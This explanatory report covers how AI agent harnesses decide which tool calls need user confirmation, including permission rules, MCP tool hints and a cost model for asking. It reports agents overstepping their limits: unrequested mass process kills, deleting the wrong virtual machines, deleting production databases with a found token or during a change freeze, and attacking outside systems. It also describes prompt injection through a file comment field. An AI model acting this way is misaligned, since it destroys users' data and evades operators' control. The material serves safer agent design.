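# User confirmation of agent actions, and who sets callback URLs, telemetry destinations and permission scopes

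## What an agent does when it acts

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, usually over many steps. A language model alone only produces text, so if someone asks it to delete a file, it can describe the deletion but not carry it out. If the same model is connected to programs that read a mailbox, change a database or run commands, its text can trigger those programs, and it can delete the file.

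Developers generally keep a person involved when an agent acts. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agents in production use as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them ask the user to approve individual operations while the agent is running. A confirmation is a pause in which a person must approve one specific action before the software executes it. Confirmations take the user's time and attention, so designers have to decide which actions justify one.

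The people who build an agent system have to decide who sets certain values that remain in effect after an action ends. A callback URL is an address to which another system later sends a result, a notice or a login code. Telemetry consists of the logs, traces and measurements that software sends about its own running to a monitoring service, which someone has to choose. A permission scope is a named set of rights, such as reading mail or deleting files, attached to an access token (the digital pass that a program presents to a service). An agent can often set all of these values in its requests if the builders let it.

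### The software around the model

The harness is the ordinary software that receives the model's requests and executes, blocks or holds them. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) notes that the word "harness" has no settled definition and proposes dividing the harness into eight components. Two of them directly determine what an agent may do. The sandbox sets the technical limits on which files, networks and processes the agent can reach. Within those limits, the permission model determines which actions go ahead automatically, which need approval and which the harness refuses. In the paper's example of a research agent that works in a browser, searching and reading are automatic, while signing in, uploading a file or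 submitting a form needs the user's approval.

A sandbox and an approval rule can fail independently. An agent in a sound sandbox can still delete the files it has been working on, and an approval rule does not stop a process that has already escaped its sandbox.

The harness can greatly affect how an agent performs and behaves. Gertler and colleagues cite a 50-task coding benchmark on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though the comparison did not control for computing effort. They also cite an evaluation that OpenAI built after its models compromised third-party systems during internal tests in July 2026. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and its standing instructions. This figure comes from the developer and covers a single evaluation,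 but it compares test conditions with production conditions, and the harness is a large part of the difference.

### One tool call from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, a company's office manager asks an agent to delete the customer export files older than 90 days, email the accountant a summary, and repeat the job every night, sending a notice when it finishes.

The harness passes the manager's message to the model together with a list of tools. Each entry in the list gives a tool's name, a description of what it does and the arguments it accepts. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with stated arguments. For the deletion it might look like this:

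```json
{
  "name": "delete_files",
  "arguments": {
    "folder": "customer-exports",
    "older_than_days": 90
  }
}
```

So far nothing has happened to any file. *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from Claude's developer, Anthropic, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model stops, and the harness reads the name and arguments and applies its rules.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes three kinds of rule for this step. A deny rule blocks a call, an ask rule sends it to the user for confirmation, and an allow rule lets it through without asking. Claude Code checks the rules in that order and applies the first one that matches, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule that covers the same call. The program enforces these rules itself, so instructions in the prompt influence what the model attempts but not what the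 program permits.

If an ask rule matches, the user sees a prompt. In Anthropic's example, the prompt displays a command that runs a project's tests and offers four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; no. The second and third answers also change what happens to later calls. In auto mode, a classifier (a separate automated check) reviews most actions in place of the person. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions in recent versions. So whether a person sees the request to delete the exports depends on settings that somebody chose earlier.

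If the manager says yes, the harness runs the deletion tool, which returns a line of text such as "214 files deleted". The harness adds that line to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes its next call or ends the task. A refusal is also returned to the model in the conversation. In Claude Code, the user can attach a comment to a "no", and the model receives it as the reason and continues working.

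Some tools run on the model provider's servers. Anthropic, for example, runs web search, web fetching and code execution itself, and the customer's application is usually notified only afterwards, so a confirmation dialogue in the customer's own harness comes too late. The customer can leave these tools switched off, but can't hold individual requests for confirmation as it can with a deletion.

### Who sets what

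Four parties have a hand in that small block of text.

The user is the person the agent works for and who answers its approval requests, here the office manager. The operator is the organisation or administrator that configures the agent, its tools and its permissions, here the company's IT department. (OpenAI's documents say "developer" for roughly the same role.) One person can be both. Anthropic assigns the roles, in its document on how Claude should behave, by what someone does in the conversation, so a programmer who builds an agent and then uses it alone has both roles. When the two are different people, the user may know little about the configuration. OpenAI (2025) notes in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a similar document for its own models, that users may be unaware of the developer's instructions and that the two may have different goals.

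Operators can usually overrule users on permissions. In Claude Code, a starting permission mode set by a project or an organisation overrides the one in a user's personal settings, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

The tool author writes the function, its description and the list of arguments it takes. The argument list determines which values the model can set. For example, the model can fill in a scheduling tool's callback URL only if the author included an argument for it. Otherwise the address has to come from somewhere else. The company using a tool often doesn't know its author. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets authors attach notes about how a tool behaves, and it requires the connecting software to treat these notes as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Without this rule, the software could accept a note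 that labels a deletion tool harmless.

The model chooses which tool to call, when to call it and what arguments to use. The protocol describes this as "model-controlled". It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call, and it prescribes no particular way of involving the user.

The model need not write every value. In OpenAI's message format, the application always sets the field that records who a message comes from, and the model cannot generate it. This field determines how much authority the message's instructions carry, so a model that could write it could give its own text more authority. The model does generate the content, and it can generate the name of the tool that should receive it. An operator can likewise prevent the model from setting an address or a set of permissions.

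### Hostile text and honest mistakes

The model receives everything it works from as input in one conversation: the operator's instructions, the manager's request, the contents of the files it opens, and the results of its tools. Prompt injection exploits this by putting text in material the agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. For example, the customer exports might include a free-text comment field where a customer has asked whatever software reads the file to send the nightly notice to an address they chose. The model reads this request, but the manager never sees it. If the model complies, it does so with the company's access rights.

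Both developers tell their models to resist this. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside documents, emails and tool results as information, not as commands. OpenAI gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority unless someone with authority delegates it. These are training goals, though, and OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the document containing this rule. Gertler and colleagues describe a reported vulnerability in a coding tool that gave an agent access to a company database. The tool treated text supplied by users the same way as trusted commands, so the agent could carry out instructions in that text using its own access rights.

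An agent can do the same damage without an attacker. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". In a real case in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database during a development task. Wang and colleagues, drawing on an earlier account, trace the deletion to an overly broad configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems it did not need to use.

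The manager's request has many gaps of this kind. The manager didn't specify whether "older than 90 days" counts from a file's creation or its last change, or whether the folder's archive counts as customer exports. The address book may also list two accountants. A person would ask or already know. An agent often has to guess, and developers partly want it to. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls for models in agentic settings to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that could ask users clarifying questions improved their task success by up to 74% over agents that could not. They also argue that a better model can't close some of these gaps, because nobody gave it the necessary information.

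### Five calls from one sentence

The manager's sentence might turn into the tool calls below. The names and arguments are illustrative, and calls that only list or read files are left out.

| Tool call | Arguments | What the manager said about them |
|---|---|---|
| `delete_files` | folder: customer exports; age: over 90 days | The age exactly, the folder loosely |
| `send_email` | to: the accountant; body: the summary | The recipient by job title |
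| `create_schedule` | task: the deletion and the email; time: 02:00 every night; callback URL: where the finishing notice goes | "Every night" and "a notice", but no address |
| `set_logging` | detail: full; destination: a monitoring service | Nothing |
| `request_access` | scopes: read files, delete files, send mail; duration: until someone revokes them | Nothing |

The agent added the last two on its own. Both are reasonable additions, because a nightly job needs standing access and somebody will want a record when it fails. But since the manager didn't ask for them, the manager's instruction can't be used to judge whether their values are right.

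Some of these arguments determine what the agent does now, such as which files it deletes tonight and what its email to the accountant says. A person can check them by looking at a list of files and a draft email. The deletion is destructive because the company may be unable to restore the files easily, and the email is externally visible if the accountant works outside the firm. For choices like these, the design question is whether to require confirmation, with the harness holding the call until the manager approves it.

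Other arguments determine where data or authority will go later. The evening the agent sets the callback URL, the logging destination and the scopes, it deletes no files and sends no messages. On later nights, notices and logs go to whatever addresses the agent wrote down, and the job runs with whatever rights it obtained. The manager can learn very little about who will read that data by inspecting an unfamiliar address. The design therefore has to settle who may choose these values, and an agent that has just read a stranger's text is a doubtful candidate.

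A single call can contain both an instruction and a destination. `create_schedule` sets when the task runs (two in the morning) and where the notice goes, and one "yes" would approve both. The email's recipient is also a destination, though the manager at least named that person.

Scheduling also makes the deletion harder to review. The manager can look through tonight's 214 files, but tomorrow's batch will be different, and nobody will be there to check it at two in the morning. Some runs of Claude Code deny a call that needs approval unless a rule or the operator's own code has granted it. The alternative is to let the agent act without asking. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes an agent that checks a feedback channel for bug reports every hour and fixes the bugs, and it recommends auto mode so that the routine runs without pausing for permission. Either way, someone has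 to decide before the job starts what it may delete unattended.

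## Which actions are destructive or externally visible

The office manager's company cannot write rules for the nightly job until it can sort the agent's actions by the harm they might do. Developers repeatedly raise two concerns about an action, whether it destroys something and whether it reaches outsiders. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks its coding agent's tool calls for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives similar examples of serious misbehaviour, including deleting cloud data without asking and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services.

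### Two definitions

A destructive action removes or overwrites something that nobody can restore without a lot of time, money or work from the people who need it back. Deleting a file is not destructive in this sense if last night's backup holds it, but it is if the only other copy is an attachment somewhere in a former colleague's mailbox, even though a determined person could find it. Only copies that the action leaves alone count, so a backup on the same disk doesn't help when the agent erases the whole disk.

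An externally visible action affects someone outside the user's environment or makes data available to them. The environment consists of the systems and people that already share the user's access. For the office manager, that means the company's file store, its mailboxes and the colleagues who use them. Where the environment ends is partly a choice. In a March 2026 post about tool labels, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol point out that "external" might mean anything outside a corporate network or beyond one machine, depending on where the software runs. The boundary can also fall within a company, since a payroll clerk may count the sales department as external.

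An action can have either property, both or neither:

| | Stays inside the environment | Reaches someone outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing lost** | Adding a row to a private spreadsheet | Emailing a summary to the accountant |
| **Something lost** | Deleting the only copy of the customer exports | Overwriting the public price list with no saved copy |

Destructive actions and externally visible ones call for different precautions. The company can recover the exports from a backup, but it can't recall the email. Limiting where the agent may send mail doesn't protect the files. Anthropic combined the two kinds of harm in a single scale from 0 to 10 when it graded flagged sessions from real use. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A single score is useful for ranking incidents, but it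 doesn't show which ones a backup could fix. A good backup would restore the deleted rows but wouldn't undo the leak.

### Writing, irreversibility, impact and the network

Most write calls don't destroy anything. Saving a new file, adding a calendar entry and appending a line to a log all change the environment but leave existing data intact. Requiring approval for every write would therefore constantly interrupt the agent for harmless additions.

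Irreversible and destructive actions overlap, but neither category contains the other. Sending an email is irreversible once the recipient has read it, but it removes nothing. Deleting a database is destructive even if the company can reverse it by spending a weekend rebuilding the data.

An action's impact is separate from whether it is destructive or externally visible. Deleting the only copy of a personal note is destructive but trivial. Anthropic reports an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to grant a cloud role with full administrative control of the account before the classifier blocked it. Granting the role would have deleted nothing and sent nothing to anyone, so it fits neither definition. An administrator could have revoked the role quickly, but until then whoever held it could have done almost anything in the account.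 A company that screens only for destructive and externally visible actions would allow such a grant, which is one reason permissions need their own rules.

Whether an action uses the network is a poor guide to whether it is externally visible. An agent that deletes a file from the company's own cloud storage sends a request over the internet, but no customer or competitor receives anything. Saving a report to a local folder sends nothing itself, but if another program synchronises that folder with a client's computer, the client receives the report. Any website's operator can log page requests, so on a literal reading every lookup would be externally visible. A workable threshold is to count a web request as externally visible only if it carries information from the user's files, messages or accounts, or changes something an outsider would notice.

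### The four hints of the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's author describe some of this in advance. In the protocol's vocabulary, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the software on the agent's side that connects to it. Since the revision of March 26, 2025, a server can attach four true-or-false hints to each tool, and the Model Context Protocol's post pairs each with something a client might do:

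| Hint | What it indicates | If absent, the client assumes | Possible use by the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | It does | If true, skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may be destructive, as opposed to purely additive | They may be | If true, show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | It is not | If true, retry after a failure |
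| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open set of outside parties | It does | If true, check the output for untrusted text and flag that data has crossed a boundary |

The defaults are deliberately pessimistic. A client that follows them treats a tool with no hints as one that changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside parties. Making the hints optional makes servers easier to write, but many servers ship without any. Clients also differ in how strictly they apply the defaults, and a strict client will interrupt the user even when a tool without hints only reads a calendar.

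A sensible author would label the office manager's mail tool as not read-only, not destructive, not idempotent (a second call sends a second email) and open-world. The deletion tool is harder to label because a single true-or-false value for "safe to repeat" cannot cover both a retry and the next scheduled run. If the connection fails and the client repeats the call a few seconds later, the old files are already gone and nothing more happens. If the scheduler makes the same call the next night, another day's exports have passed the 90-day mark and the tool deletes those too.

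The hints also match the two definitions only loosely. `destructiveHint` separates changes that only add from changes that may delete or overwrite, but it doesn't indicate how hard they would be to undo. Overwriting a document with a full version history gets the same value as erasing the only copy. `openWorldHint` partly covers what a tool returns, such as web search results written by strangers, which may contain a prompt injection. A search tool and a mail tool would therefore both have this hint set to true. The closest match for "externally visible" is a tool that is open-world and not read-only.

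Clients can use the hints in rules that the harness enforces. The protocol's maintainers give two examples, requiring approval for every destructive tool and blocking open-world tools once a session has touched private data. The second rule guards against the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages out, which can't be detected from the label on any single tool. According to the same post, clients mostly used the hints to decide when to show a confirmation. None displayed the hints in the approval prompt or let users filter tools by them. The closest thing in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had switched on.

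### How much an untrusted hint is worth

The hints come from the tool's author, who may be careless or dishonest. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, reviewed the original proposal and thought the hints would be very useful if a client could trust them, but he wondered how a client would use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, who wrote the proposal, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the display name.

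The pessimistic defaults strengthen this objection. Each default is already the most cautious value, so a hint can only make a strict client less cautious. The client already treats a deletion tool as destructive, so marking it that way changes nothing, but marking it as read-only may lead the client to drop the confirmation. A dishonest author therefore has a reason to falsify exactly the hints that affect a careful client's behavior.

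The protocol's designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint, making distrust the default, and letting clients decide how much to rely on hints based on how well they know the source. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a reference page for programmers, states more firmly that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

This compromise works reasonably well where one organisation controls both the client and the server. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can check their labels and base its policy on them. The compromise offers much less to a person who has installed a server found online. According to the Model Context Protocol's maintainers, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust, so they accept the server's labels once it is installed. The maintainers advise using network controls or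 a sandbox for anything that must be guaranteed.

### Proposals for finer labels

Even an honest label can be too coarse. By March 2026, contributors had filed five proposals for new annotations or closely related features. Three would each add one hint (`unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`). A fourth would add a comprehensive set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. Contributors at GitHub and OpenAI filed the fifth, on trust and sensitivity, after running into gaps while using the protocol in production.

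The trust and sensitivity proposal would label data as well as tools. According to a summary attached to the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, a server could mark a result as sensitive or private, and the mark would stay with the data through later calls. A client could then detect that text about to be emailed came from a private record, which it couldn't learn from a fixed label on the mail tool.

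SEP-1862, called "tool resolution", deals with tools that can do several things. A single file-management tool might read, move and delete files, and a fixed label has to reflect the worst of the three. Under the proposal, the client would send the server the arguments of the intended call and receive labels for that call alone, so a call that only reads would no longer be labelled destructive. The labels would still come from the server, so Spahr-Summers's objection applies to them too.

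Neither idea is part of the standard yet. The Model Context Protocol's interest group on annotations adopted a charter in April 2026 that lists both as drafts, and a mid-July copy still does. The charter also leaves open whether labels should be able to change between calls. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, asked how a client would behave differently if it saw the new labels in an early version of the comprehensive set. That is a fair question, and some of the finer distinctions would change what a client does. *MCP tool annotations* (2026), an unofficial blog post, suggests a `reversibleHint` to separate moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently, and an `egressHint` for data leaving the system. A client could allow a move to the trash but hold a permanent deletion, or check the recipient only when data is leaving.

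### Hard cases

*Trash and permanent deletion.* Moving a file to the trash is not destructive as long as someone can still restore it. At the hosting company Railway, whether a deletion could be undone depended on how it was made. A customer who deleted a database volume (a unit of storage) through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API, the interface that other programs use, took effect at once. After a customer lost a volume on April 13, 2026, an employee explained in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the recovery window applied only to the dashboard. An undo window also helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If the office manager's job wrongly deletes files on a Friday night, a 48-hour window closes before anyone is back at work.

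Saving an email draft in the user's own mailbox is neither destructive nor externally visible, and the user can rewrite or discard the draft. Sending it makes it visible to others. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) describes training the agent to ask before it finalises actions that affect the state of the world, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. Whether a draft is externally visible depends on who can open the mailbox. If the agent leaves a draft about a supplier's contract in an account that the supplier's staff also use, they can read it before it is sent.

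Whether a code push is externally visible depends on its destination. Programmers "push" code when they upload their latest changes to a repository, a shared store that keeps the code and its history. A push to the team's private repository stays inside the environment, while an identical push to a public one publishes the code to everybody. Even the command may be the same, since the destination is often specified in a settings file. Anthropic says its classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the push runs. An ordinary push only adds to the history, but a forced push can also be destructive because it can replace what was there.

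*Discarding uncommitted work.* Git, the program that most developers use to track versions, can reset a project to its last saved version, or "commit", which discards every change made since. The command destroys nothing if there are no such changes, but after an afternoon of uncommitted work it may destroy the only copy. Because its effect depends on the state of the folder, Anthropic's classifier receives the repository's current status before it evaluates such a command.

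*Changing a sharing setting.* Opening a document to anyone with the link is externally visible because outsiders can then read it, even though the agent sends and deletes nothing. Closing access later does not retrieve the copies they have made. The ChatGPT agent card treats editing permissions on cloud documents as a critical action, alongside high-stakes messages and financial transactions. Narrowing access is also visible, since the people who lose it will notice, but the user can restore it.

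A read request can disclose private data. To fetch a web page, a program sends the site an address. A search for a customer's name puts the name in that address, and the site's operator receives it. The search tool modifies nothing, so an honest developer would label it read-only, and a client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would send the request without asking the user. As a precaution, OpenAI restricted even read requests when it launched the ChatGPT agent. The agent's terminal could make only read requests, and only for images and certain datasets. For a similar reason, the Model Context Protocol's specification recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before a call, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks.

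In four of these cases, any single label on the tool would sometimes be wrong. The effect of the push depends on its destination, that of the reset on the state of the folder, that of the deletion on the route to the service, and that of the web request on what the agent wrote into the address. To be safe, a tool's author can label it for its worst use, but then the user gets a warning on every routine call.

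### Recorded cases of destruction that nobody requested

Anthropic describes a long-running session inside the company in which Claude attempted to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the small units that run software on a computing cluster. Claude had also queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. The attempted action was destructive, because interrupted jobs lose unsaved work, but it was not externally visible, because everything belonged to Anthropic. Anthropic, which sells the classifier, gives only a brief account and doesn't say what the user had asked for.

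Labeling the tool in advance would have helped little in this case. An agent usually stops processes and deletes jobs through a general command-line tool, which can do nearly anything. The only accurate label for such a tool is "destructive", and that label covers listing a folder as well as killing two thousand processes. The warning signs were the verb and the number of targets, which appear only when the agent writes the call.

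Anthropic gives another internal case, in which the action was externally visible but not destructive. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A filter for destructive commands would have missed this, but the classifier denied the action and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

In the case that OpenAI published in July 2026, the agent applied the user's approval of a destructive action to the wrong machines. The user had authorised it to delete three remote virtual machines, which the card numbers 1, 2 and 3. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, could not find those names where it looked and substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed active processes and forcibly removed worktrees, the folders in which developers keep working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work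 on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

This action was destructive and stayed inside the company. The details come from a summary that OpenAI's automated monitor wrote of internal traffic, so they are first-hand but condensed. OpenAI gives such behaviour as an example of severity level 3 on its scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol behaved this way more often than its predecessor, though still rarely.

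Even an accurate "destructive" label would not have distinguished the right action from the wrong one, because deleting machine 1 and deleting machine 5 are the same operation. The error was that the machines in the call did not match the machines the user named. Tool resolution would not catch this either, because the server would receive the arguments but not the user's request. Some part of the harness has to compare the arguments with the request.

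GPT-5.6 also deleted users' files because of a mistake in a single argument. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI acknowledged a handful of cases, all in a mode without sandbox protection. OpenAI explained that the model tried to change the variable that holds the home directory's location so that it pointed to a temporary folder, but mistakenly wiped the home directory itself. A reviewer who saw only the command might have approved it as routine cleanup of a temporary folder, because a variable's name does not show which folder it points to when the command runs.

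The best-documented deletion of a production database happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to April 24, 2026. According to the founder, Jer Crane, quoted in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. Without being told to, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's host. The volume held both the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

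Railway's own account agrees on the essentials. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to call the deletion function directly. The token gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's system treated the request like one from any authorised script. Railway later recovered the data from its own copies, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports.

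The deletion was destructive, although someone eventually reversed it. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) puts the outage at more than 30 hours, and for a time Crane believed that his latest usable backup was three months old. The deletion was also externally visible, since the rental firms that depended on PocketOS lost access to their bookings. The agent's written "confession", which drew much of the attention, is weaker evidence than the two companies' accounts, because a model produces such an explanation afterwards, when asked, and it may not match what led to the action.

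Labels could not have prevented this deletion, because the agent did not use a labelled tool. Railway offered a protocol server with a fixed set of tools, and its dashboard had an undo window, but the agent bypassed both by sending a request straight to the API. The instructions in PocketOS's project settings didn't stop it either. In the Replit case of July 2025, the user had gone further and declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway. Even a harmless addition is unwelcome during a freeze, and a tool's author cannot know about the freeze when writing a label.

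Railway responded by announcing on May 1, in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), that a volume deleted through the API is now kept for 48 hours so that the deletion can be undone, as with deletions through the dashboard. The same request with the same token is now much less destructive, whichever tool or script sends it and however that tool or script is labelled. The protection covers only the deletion of volumes, so it doesn't apply if an agent connects to the database and deletes the records inside.

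## When an action should wait for the user's approval

The value of a confirmation depends on how much harm it prevents and how much it interrupts the user's work. Railway's 48-hour undo window reduces the loss from a mistaken deletion, so there is less reason to ask the user before deleting.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose the harness can either carry out an action at once or ask the user first. Asking is the better of the two when

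p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × V

The left side is the average loss that the confirmation prevents. The right side is its cost, made up of the interruption itself and the value lost when the user refuses an action they actually wanted. For the office manager's deletion, assuming that the company has no backup, the values might be:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the user does not want this action | 0.5% |
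| d | Chance that the reviewer catches an unwanted action | 13.6% |
| L | Loss if an unwanted action goes ahead | $20,000 |
| c | Cost of interrupting the user | $1 |
| f | Chance that the user refuses an action they want | 1% |
| V | Value of a wanted action | $50 |

The detection rate comes from research on how well people review an agent's requests. The other values are illustrative.

With these values, asking prevents an average loss of $13.60 and costs about $1.50, so the harness should ask. Asking is worthwhile even though the reviewer misses about six mistakes in seven, because the potential loss is so large. If the company keeps a backup and can restore the files for $100, asking prevents an average loss of only $0.07, and the harness should go ahead without it. Asking breaks even when a mistake would cost the company about $2,200.

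The inequality comes from subtracting the average result of one option from that of the other. Acting at once is worth (1 − p) × V − p × L, since the company gains V when the manager wants the deletion and loses L otherwise. Asking first is worth (1 − p) × (1 − f) × V − p × (1 − d) × L − c. The difference is positive exactly when the inequality holds.

Designers rarely know p. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives a rough idea of it for Operator, an early agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday use and found 13 errors. Eight were reversible within minutes, and the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe.

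Newer models make fewer such mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. Tenten, a site for developers, gives the rates of unintended behaviour on OpenAI's internal computer-use test as 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra. These rates don't translate directly into p for an ordinary deletion, but they suggest that p is falling. If p in the example fell tenfold, to 0.05%, the confirmation would prevent an average loss of $1.36, slightly less than it costs. However, people may respond to better agents by giving them access to more valuable systems, which would raise L.

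### Asking, acting or leaving it alone

This way of deciding when software should ask goes back to Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read incoming email and offered to create calendar appointments. LookOut used the text of each message to estimate the probability that the user wanted an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user or went ahead, whichever had the highest expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability). Asking is safer than acting if the user doesn't want the service and slightly worse if they do, so it tends to be the best choice when the probability falls between two thresholds.

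The comparison for an agent should also include doing nothing. With the values in the table, the deletion loses an average of $50.25 if the agent acts at once and $38.15 if it asks first. If the agent leaves the files alone, the company gains and loses nothing. Asking first is therefore better than acting at once, but the company would do better to forbid the deletion. A backup would be better still, because it would reduce the loss from a wrong deletion to $100, and deleting without confirmation would then gain an average of $49.25.

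Under Horvitz's thresholds, the agent in this example should act without asking if p is below about 0.055%, ask if p is between 0.055% and 0.28%, and leave the files alone if p is higher. The range for asking is narrow because the reviewer catches so few mistakes. If the reviewer caught 90% of mistakes, the range would run from 0.008% to 2.4%. Horvitz has no separate term for a user who misses the error. This mattered less for LookOut, since people can usually tell at a glance whether they want an appointment.

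An interruption's timing also affects how disruptive it is. Horvitz treats an unwanted interruption as more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else. LookOut waited longer before offering help if the message was long, and if the user didn't respond to a question, LookOut withdrew.

### What the inequality leaves out

Each additional request lowers d for the others. Suppose the manager reviews ten deletion requests a week, each preventing an average loss of $13.60. The IT department then adds confirmations for forty harmless calendar changes, and the manager, now used to clicking "yes", catches only 10% of mistaken deletions. Each deletion request now prevents an average loss of $10, so the company loses $36 a week in protection, on top of the time spent on forty new interruptions. The department will miss that $36 if it applies the inequality only to the calendar changes.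 Huang and Zhou (2026) describe the same dilemma in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*: too many prompts lead users to approve by reflex, and too few allow irreversible damage.

The loss may also fall on outsiders. If the agent sends customer records to the wrong address, the company might lose $500 and its customers $50,000. With p and d as before, a company that counts only its own loss puts the benefit of asking at $0.34 and doesn't ask. If it counts everyone's losses, the benefit is $34.34. Even then, the manager answers the request, and the customers have no say.

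The average loss can also understate the danger to a small firm. A 0.5% chance of losing $20,000 costs $100 on average, but a firm that could not survive the loss has good reason to pay more than $100 to avoid that risk.

The inequality covers one action, while an agent may take dozens. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue that Horvitz's approach doesn't extend to long tasks, where an early mistake can ruin the later steps. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time. A user who checks only at the end risks redoing most of the work, while checking every step takes up the time the agent was supposed to save.

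Zhou and colleagues therefore calculate when the user should check the agent's work. Their model adds up the expected time for the user to inspect the agent's progress, trace an error back to its first wrong step and correct it, and for the agent to redo the work from there. An algorithm works backwards from the final step to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time. They tested it with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

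The study shows that people don't always find confirmations a nuisance, but it measures efficiency, not protection from harm. The model assumes that a user who looks at the agent's work can tell whether it is right, but participants in the preliminary study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The model also assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step, but an agent can't undo an email that has reached the wrong person. This kind of schedule suits image editing, but an irreversible step needs a check immediately before it, regardless of where the schedule places the other checks.

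### Alternatives to confirmation

A designer can often reduce the expected loss without relying on someone to spot a mistake in a dialogue box.

| Alternative | How it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | Reduces the loss after a mistake | Sent emails, disclosed data, errors that nobody notices in time |
| Delayed execution | Gives the user time to cancel | Urgent actions, or jobs that nobody is watching |
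| Preview | Shows the effect in advance | Effects that depend on later changes or on other people's reactions |
| Saving a draft | Leaves the final step to the user | Actions with no draft form, such as stopping a running process |
| Refusal | Prevents the agent's mistake entirely | Tasks that cannot succeed without the action |

*Undo* works best for destructive actions inside the user's environment. It does little for externally visible ones, because the recipient of an email may read it within seconds. (The "undo send" button in some mail programs works by holding the message back briefly, so it is really a delay.)

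A storage system that keeps deleted files can restore them exactly, but an agent has to work out what it changed. OpenAI trains its agents to reverse their own changes while protecting the user's. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that, on difficult tests with long sessions, the model scored 0.18 for perfect reversal and 0.53 for preserving the user's work. These scores are well above the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex's 0.01 and 0.08, but far too low for a designer to treat L as small on the grounds that the agent can undo its own changes.

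If nobody responds, a delayed action goes ahead, while an action that needs confirmation stays blocked. The manager's job runs at two in the morning, when everybody is asleep, so a one-hour delay would protect nothing. A confirmation would protect the files but stall the job until morning. A better arrangement is to list the files during the day and delete them two working days later unless the manager objects.

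A preview only helps if someone reads it, so it mostly makes a confirmation or a delay more effective. It can also go out of date. If the agent shows the manager 214 files and then searches the folder again before deleting, it may delete a 215th that the manager never saw. The harness can avoid this by deleting only the files in the preview.

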